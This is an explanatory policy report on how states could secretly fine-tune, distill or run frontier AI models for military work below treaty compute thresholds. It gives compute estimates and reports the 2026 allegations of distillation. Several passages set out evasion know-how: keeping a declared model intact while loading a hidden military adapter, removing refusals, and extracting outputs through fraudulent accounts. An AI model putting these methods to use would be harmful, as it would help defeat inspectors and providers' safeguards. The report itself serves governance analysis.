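# Secret military adaptation of frontier AI models below compute thresholds

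## What does a compute threshold cover, and what does it leave out?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that most proposals for an international AI agreement do too. Secret military adaptation begins after a model has been assessed under such a rule. The model's owner changes it, or simply runs it, for military work that the owner does not disclose.

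Suppose a state has joined a treaty that has an inspection agency. A company there trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) using more compute than the treaty's threshold, and the state declares the model. Inspectors visit the data centre and find that the records of the training run match the declaration. Some months later, the defence ministry copies the model to a closed network, trains it further on intelligence reports and starts using it. This takes a small fraction of the original run's compute. If the treaty applies only to training runs above the threshold, the state does not have to make a second declaration to the agency.

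### What training and running a model consume

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further.

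Developers train models in stages. Pre-training, the first large run, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

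In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on a large number of answers produced by another model, the teacher. The developer can do this without having the teacher's weights. Inference means running a finished model, which produces tokens in reply to a prompt while its weights stay the same.

Two formulas convert these activities into FLOP. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in processing a given token (many current models use only some of their weights for each one), and let D be the number of training tokens. Then:

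- training compute: C ≈ 6ND
- inference compute: about 2N per token

Passing one token through a model with N weights takes 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training also needs a backward pass to find out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the computer must calculate corrections for each layer's inputs as well as its weights, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N operations, bringing the total to about 6N per token.

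Both formulas omit the computation that relates each token to the others in the text. Kaplan and colleagues treat this computation as a small part of the total when the text's length in tokens is less than about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). The formulas therefore underestimate the compute used for very long texts.

Take as a standing example a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

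C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the model took nearly five times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Running it takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it would have to process 120 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on, before running it took as much compute as training it did.

### Why proposals use compute as the trigger

Governments that distrust each other need a trigger that both can calculate. Training compute is a total, and so differs from the speed of a chip; Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken it to the distance that a car has travelled. There are two ways to arrive at it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, accepts either the 6ND estimate or a calculation from the hardware:

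compute = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved

The Commission asks for a compute estimate accurate to within 30%. This is loose by engineering standards but accurate enough for a rule whose thresholds differ by factors of ten.

The hardware needed for a large training run also makes the run hard to hide. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at peak speed. At half that speed, training the example model would take 25,000 A100s about twenty weeks. Newer chips shorten the job, but it remains an industrial-scale project that depends on hardware from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues report that compute has a practical appeal for treaty drafters because chips are physical goods that a government can detect, count and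 withhold.

Developers also know in advance how much compute a training run will use, because runs on this scale cost many millions of dollars and are planned carefully. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator can therefore demand security measures before the weights exist. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model.

Compute thresholds are useful only because training compute is related to a model's ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, over many orders of magnitude. Under their fitted curve for well-planned training, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks, and models that perform better tend to have greater potential for harm, but each of these relationships is loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls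 training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", suitable as a first filter but not as a basis for high-stakes decisions.

The link between compute and ability also weakens over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model after two years with about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. This is why the usual advice is to revise thresholds regularly.

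Some would go further and let the amount of compute alone decide whether the agency has jurisdiction, whoever the developer is and whatever the model is for. The closest support in the literature on thresholds is Heim and Koessler's observation that a compute provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. An inspector who needs only that figure doesn't have to judge intentions, which would be hopeless with a general-purpose model because the same weights can summarise medical records or intercepted messages. A military exemption would let a state take any run out of inspectors' reach by calling it military. But without an exemption, foreign inspectors would also come to military training runs, and states may refuse the treaty for that reason.

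The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, comes close to this model. According to MIRI's *Summary*, each signatory agrees not to conduct or permit training above the prohibited limits, and to report smaller but still substantial runs together with their code, data and estimated FLOP. Purpose still matters in one case, because the treaty's technical body may authorise specialised runs, for instance for narrow medical uses.

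### The run, the derivative, the copy and the use

A compute threshold applies regardless of purpose, so every training run above it must be declared. In the defence ministry case, the state did declare the run, but the model acquired a military purpose only later. Distinguishing four things that a rule could apply to helps show what the threshold leaves out.

| Object of the rule | In the ministry's case | New training compute, for the example model |
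|---|---|---|
| Training run | The company's original run | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Derivative | The version fine-tuned on intelligence reports | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, if fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute |
| Copy of the weights | The file on the closed network | None |
| Use | The daily analysis of new reports | None (inference takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) |

A threshold based only on training compute covers the original training run, but whether it also covers a model adapted from that run depends on how the drafters count compute. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pre-training alone. Fine-tuning then usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune so often that measuring every version would be a heavy burden. They accepted, though, that post-training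 improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their advice is now dated. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, which a count of pre-training omits.

The European Commission uses a broader count, which includes fine-tuning and, when a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them. By that method, the ministry's version starts with the full 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above the threshold from its first day. Counting the earlier compute creates a legal duty, but it adds no physical evidence of the ministry's work. The ministry's own run is a hundred times smaller than the one the inspectors came to check, so they would have to learn of it some other way.

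Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can keep a model below a threshold even when inherited compute counts. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, but does not require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose that the example model writes a trillion tokens of answers, and the ministry trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them once. Writing the answers takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³, so the student's total is 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of its teacher's. The compute formulas don't measure how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps, which has to be tested.

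Copying a model involves no training, so no compute threshold, however low, would detect it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by including unmodified copies in its definition of a "covered model derivative". The term, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also included certain fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. An inspecting agency has reason to distinguish copies from modified versions, because the weights leave the site that inspectors know when they are copied, and the ministry can do nothing on its closed network until it has a copy.

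Much of the writing on loopholes is about developers who try to obtain a capable model while staying under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to do this, including fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging them, and using more compute when the model is run. The state in the example crossed the threshold openly. It can use the same techniques afterwards more easily, because it already has a frontier model and doesn't need to hide how it got one.

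*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked American executive order on AI and the emerging British code of practice, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a trained model. Ansari considers thresholds useful for initial screening but unable to govern what happens after training. Ansari also assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

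Scher and colleagues say they largely leave inference aside because their framework aims to prevent dangerous models from being created. They concede that if a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference already existed, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures. Their reason for leaving inference aside therefore doesn't apply to a treaty that lets states keep and run their declared frontier models if those models are already good enough for the military work in question.

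## How much compute does it take to fine-tune a frontier model for military work?

Fine-tuning a frontier model on military text takes very little compute compared with the original training. For the example model, with its 200 billion active parameters, one pass over 200 million tokens of specialised text takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one part in 200,000 of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning can take far more, and at least one developer has reportedly used as much compute for it as for pre-training. The ministry's compute needs therefore depend on whether it wants a model that can use its doctrine and vocabulary, or one that is better at a skill such as planning or finding software flaws.

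### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of the text they want it to produce. They follow the same steps as in pre-training and adjust every weight, but the adjustments have to be small because large ones damage what the model has already learned. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, for the American military. Making the adjustments ten times larger, with the other settings unchanged, doubled the error on a test of general military knowledge.

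The examples can be raw documents or pairs of questions and answers. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used both to adapt a small Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, to American military doctrine. The researchers, who work at two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces and the defence department. These contained about 126 million tokens, of which 107 million remained after the team removed duplicates and weak passages. A larger model then wrote 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from a sample of these documents and from ten years of official defence news, which came to another 37 million tokens. All the documents and news together come to fewer than the 200 million tokens in the example.

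The cost follows from the training formula:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. At that rate, the ministry's run takes about four hours. However, that rate is the chips' peak speed, which they don't sustain in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for supervised training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The run would then take 12 to 28 hours and cost about $290 to $1,350.

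A ministry will probably need more than one run to get the result it wants. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out more than forty full tuning runs before they settled on a model. Forty runs of the example's size add up to 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the original training compute. That total is still just under 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring a single run under MIRI's draft treaty.

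These figures are far below the 1% of pre-training compute that Heim and Koessler described as usual for fine-tuning in 2024. At 1%, the example model could process 400 billion tokens, 2,000 times as many as in the ministry's run. Few ministries have that much specialised text worth training on. The scarce inputs are good data and people who can tell whether the model's answers are right. For example, three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted three of the four tests that FitzGerald and colleagues used.

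### Low-rank adaptation

Engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the best-known way of doing this in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Each large table of weights, W, stays fixed, and the computer learns a correction that it forms by multiplying two narrow tables, B and A:

adapted table = W + BA

Suppose W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268 million weights. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows (a "rank" of 16), together they hold about 524,000 numbers, roughly one five-hundredth as many. The correction can alter every weight in W, but only in patterns that these few rows and columns can express, which limits how much the model can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that models learned less programming and mathematics with this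 method than with full fine-tuning, but also lost less of their other abilities.

LoRA cuts computation by only about a third, even though the correction it trains is small. Each token still passes through the whole model in both directions, so the computer skips only the calculation of changes to the fixed weights, which is about 2N of the 6N operations per token. The example run would still take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. LoRA saves more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the computer also stores the pending adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. If the example model has 200 billion weights in total, that comes to 3.2 terabytes, the memory of forty H100s. The fixed weights alone fit on five, although the text being processed also needs some room. Sixteen H100s are therefore enough for LoRA, while full fine-tuning would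 usually occupy at least forty for a shorter time.

The correction is also a separate file. For the example model, it would be less than a gigabyte, while the model itself is about 400 gigabytes. A ministry could keep a copy of the weights that matches the state's declaration exactly and load a classified correction only when it wants the military version.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored, but it doesn't need answers written in advance. A program, a person or another model scores several attempts at each task, and the training reinforces the better ones. For military work, the task might be to write a supply plan that meets a deadline in a simulation, or to answer an old intelligence question that analysts have since resolved.

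This takes more compute than supervised training because the model has to produce its own training text. Suppose the ministry writes 10,000 tasks, has the model make 16 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, and repeats the whole set ten times. That comes to 16 billion tokens. Producing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so the total is about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is a hundred times the compute of the text run, but only about 1/1,900 of the compute used in the original training. Chips also do this work less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume they run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, so at their prices the run would cost about $54,000 to $430,000.

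DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published unusually detailed figures for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800 chips (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for about 198 hours to train a first version by reinforcement learning alone, then for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, which cost $294,000 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, on top of about $6 million for the base model. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, puts the base model's pre-training at 2.66 million chip-hours, so post-training added about 5.5% to that.

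The supervised part of R1's training was small even by that standard. DeepSeek used 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens and, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports, went through them twice. That is 8.6 billion tokens, or about 1/1,700 of the 14.8 trillion used in pre-training. An equally large supervised stage would take about 10²² FLOP for the example model.

Other developers have used much more compute for post-training. Before September 2024, most language models took about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports secondhand that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent equal amounts on pre-training and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent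 So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million in total. If half of the chip time went to reinforcement learning, that stage took more than 800 times as much chip time as all of R1's post-training. Chips work less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so if the equal split was of money or chip time, reinforcement learning would have accounted for less than half of the FLOP.

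A company that starts from an existing base model can use more compute for post-training than was used to pre-train that model. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes the code editor company Cursor as saying that it did this for its model Composer 1.5. A ministry that tried to build a new skill this way would have a much larger training run to hide. But if the declared model can already reason and write code, the ministry gets those abilities with the weights and needs compute only to train the missing ones.

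Closing a large skill gap through reinforcement learning could take a lot of compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the methods have probably become more efficient since. It adds that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

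### What specialisation has gained in tests

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the benefits of post-training on one scale, by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a test. Most of the techniques they examined were equivalent to more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times, while usually costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Their survey covered prompting and the use of software tools as well as fine-tuning, and it predates today's reasoning models.

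The defence studies are newer and narrower. Park and colleagues tested their model after each stage of training, on questions about doctrine and defence news that they had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Chip-hours for the stage (Nvidia B200) | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base version | – | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| after training on documents | 4 | 78.5 | 60.7 |
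| after training on questions and answers | 102 | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| after training on better and worse answers | 60 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own chat version | – | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5, without tuning | – | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The whole adaptation took about 166 chip-hours, most of it for question-and-answer and preference training. This training used more general examples than military ones. The general examples helped the model keep its other skills, and its average score on general tests hardly changed.

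The rise from 72% to 86% overstates what the military material added, because the base version had not yet learned to follow instructions. The gain over Alibaba's own chat version is about nine points. Park and colleagues also trained a version on question-and-answer pairs without first training it on the documents, and it scored 84.6%. Most of the military knowledge needed for the test was therefore available from the pairs. The same model family and much the same procedure produced both the pairs and the test, which may have favoured the tuned model. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the test questions and found them acceptable, but correct answers about doctrine do not show that the model can produce a sound operational plan.

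GPT-5, which had no special training, still beat the tuned model by six points. FitzGerald and colleagues came closer to GPT-5 with a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the two models on four tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model won three of the twelve comparisons and lost two, with no statistically significant difference in the other seven.

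Those seven ties are weak evidence of equality. Three of the tests have fewer than 450 questions, and on the one for combat medics the tuned model made 32% more errors than GPT-5 at the middle setting, yet the difference was not statistically significant. The wins on the 5,000-question general test are stronger evidence, but they are small. FitzGerald and colleagues work for the company that sells the model, and they keep the tests secret for security reasons. They compare the tuned model with GPT-5 rather than with the untuned gpt-oss-20b, so their results don't show how much of the military score came from tuning.

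Work on satellite images found larger differences. In *SAMChat* (2025), the base version of a two-billion-parameter model found about 97 of 203 secluded military sites, while GPT-4 and Claude found 68 or fewer. A version trained further in reasoning found almost twice as many as the base version. The general models were not specialised for overhead images, and this narrow task leaves more room for improvement than questions about published doctrine. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French study, also found that adapting a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to defence improved its knowledge of the subject with no loss of general ability.

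All of these studies tuned small models, but the ministry in the example holds a frontier model. Tuning can add little on a test where an untuned GPT-5 already answers 92% of the questions correctly. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a few days of chip time can bring a small model close to a much larger general one on a defined military subject.

### Does fine-tuning turn a civilian model into a military one?

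Pistillo and Villalobos report a general view that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's existing abilities without adding much to them. They estimate that fine-tuning must use 14.4% of the original training compute before it improves general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%. The ministry's run uses nearly 30,000 times less compute than that. On this view, the text run can make the model better at a narrow military subject without making it more capable in general.

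Some models can do military work but decline it because developers train general models to refuse requests about violence or weapons. Refusal rates vary widely. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found rates of up to 98.2% on questions written by US Army veterans. But *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military law and doctrine, found almost no refusals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model declined questions about when troops may fire. Where a model does refuse, removing the refusals makes it far more useful to a ministry without adding any knowledge or skill. A developer that cooperates with the ministry can supply a version with fewer restrictions.

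A ministry can often supply a model with facts through retrieval instead of training. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two approaches on small models. Retrieval consistently did better than training on raw text, both for facts covered in the models' original training and for entirely new ones. It also suits intelligence reports that arrive daily, because the model can use them without being retrained. FitzGerald and colleagues' product retrieves documents and cites them in its answers, even though its model has had military training.

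However, retrieval uses compute on every question. FitzGerald and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens of retrieved text per question and 25 questions per user each working day. Processing those tokens takes the example model 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per question, so in a year 48 users would use as much compute as the fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning is more attractive when the subject is stable, there are many users, or the answers must follow a fixed format.

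The claim that fine-tuning can turn a civilian model into a military one is strongest for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning methods that spread after September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A gain that large is more than a change in style, and R1 shows that a developer can pursue it with about 5% of the chip time used to train the base model. A defense ministry with good simulations and reliable scoring could therefore produce skills that the declared model lacked. If it trained the model only on documents, it would mostly get one that applies its existing skills to military material.

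### Models that resist fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to build models that outsiders cannot easily adapt to harmful ends. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their protections survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that some that had looked durable could fail when the test was changed slightly.

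Leaving the dangerous material out of pre-training has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, with no visible loss of other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. That is 1.5 times as many tokens as in the ministry's run, so filtering can make a short run on specialised text ineffective. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt, as a retrieval system does.

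Filtering the training data offers less protection against a state that adapts its own model. Knowledge of biological weapons is a narrow subject that a developer can remove with little harm to the model's other abilities, whereas military planning draws on logistics, geography, engineering and programming, which civilian users also need. The developer would have to filter the data before pre-training, perhaps years before the ministry asked for the weights, and its own government may be the customer. A state trying to restore the knowledge could also train the model for longer than any run in the experiment. Training the example model on three billion tokens, ten times as many, would take 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for its original training.

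## Can a model's abilities be copied through its answers?

Distillation can give a student model a large part of its teacher's ability. Published experiments show this most clearly for mathematics and programming. The student learns much less about subjects that the answers don't cover, and its final ability depends heavily on how capable it was before distillation. Even so, a state without a frontier model could use distillation to gain some of a foreign model's abilities with very little compute.

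### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Suppose that after "the convoy crossed the", the teacher gives "river" a probability of 0.6, "bridge" 0.3 and "border" 0.1. In distillation from full probabilities, the student trains on all of these numbers. The training brings the student's probabilities, q, closer to the teacher's, p, by reducing this sum over the vocabulary:

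loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

In distillation from text, the student gets only the word that the software picked. If that was "river", the loss is −log q(river), and the example doesn't show that "bridge" was half as likely. But if the teacher answers many times and the software picks words according to their probabilities, "river" appears 60% of the time and "bridge" 30%, so the average loss is the same as in the formula. Training on text therefore leads the student towards the same result, but takes more examples.

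A developer can use the teacher's full probabilities only if it runs the teacher itself or the provider discloses them. Any paying customer can collect text by sending questions and keeping the replies. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) traces the formal method of distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others, and cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that "synthetic data" is a better name for what language-model developers do now.

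A teacher model can also help without supplying any text to imitate. It can write tasks for the student's reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts, so that the student learns from scores.

### What the student acquires

When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also trained several smaller "student" models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1. A student built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen base scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. Training on the teacher model's examples was therefore far more effective for this model than reinforcement learning alone. Size still mattered, since a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

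Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples in *s1* (2025). They collected a Gemini model's reasoning on 1,000 selected questions and trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it in 26 minutes, using sixteen H100s. The model's score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%. The model probably already knew the mathematics from its earlier training and learned from the examples how to reason at length, because a thousand examples can't teach that much mathematics. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little, but these gains are large.

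*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers mainly learned its style. Human raters thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and skills that the copied answers didn't cover.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, claims that more can carry over from today's reasoning models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's research found distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If so, a ministry could train a student on exchanges about ordinary programming and analysis and gain some military ability as well. But the report gives no data from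 this research, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

A student can also improve beyond what it copied. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, supervised training on a stronger model's outputs lets a student solve more of the problems in its later reinforcement learning, and so learn from harder ones. Fudan University says that a model's answers don't transfer the design of its network or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. Anthropic says that safeguards against misuse don't transfer either, though a defence ministry may not want them.

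### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleged that three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly four fifths of the total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had gone through services that resell access. It based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. By September, it had published much higher figures and named four more companies:

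| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
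| SenseTime | – | no figure |

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a February letter to lawmakers in which OpenAI accused China of "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

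In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, beginning in July, to extract its models' reasoning, which users can't see. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, mostly on two days, and noted that OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded.

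The newest allegations have the weakest evidence. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the claim rests largely on anonymous sources, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

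Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and believed Moonshot's model was processing it. In such a case, a military user gets help from a foreign model without training a model.

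### What 16 million exchanges would cost to train on

Anthropic counted exchanges and not tokens, so a compute estimate needs an assumption about their length. Suppose that each exchange has 2,000 tokens, including the prompt, and that a student with 30 billion active parameters trains on all of them once:

- tokens: (1.6 × 10⁷) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰
- training compute: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

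This is about 1/8,300 of the example model's training compute, and below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a run to be monitored. At the chip efficiencies and prices that Denain and Wu assume for supervised training, the run would cost between $7,000 and $32,000. If the example model were the teacher, it would use about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on its provider's chips to process the same tokens, more than twice the student's training compute.

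The result is proportional to the assumed length. Long programming sessions averaging 20,000 tokens would raise it to 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, would take about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures are above MIRI's monitoring level but far below the thresholds for frontier models.

Most of the compute behind such a student goes into training its base model. Training a base model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 470 times as much as the distillation run. Even if regulators count both, the total stays below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may not have to train a base model, since companies such as Alibaba publish theirs.

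### How much did the copied answers contribute?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

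The published evidence can't settle the question. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions, yet concedes that the public record doesn't show how heavily any particular laboratory relies on distillation. The agencies' advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

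The number of exchanges is a poor guide too. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account would total 300 million tokens, about 7% of the text in R1's supervised fine-tuning set. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and a grade from Claude may be more useful to a developer than its length suggests. The experiments with R1 and s1 make a sizeable effect plausible in mathematics and programming, but they can't show how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude rather than from the company's own work.

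Chinese responses range from denying the American claims to defending distillation. O'Brien reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless, and that its embassy in Washington opposed the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu that month defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

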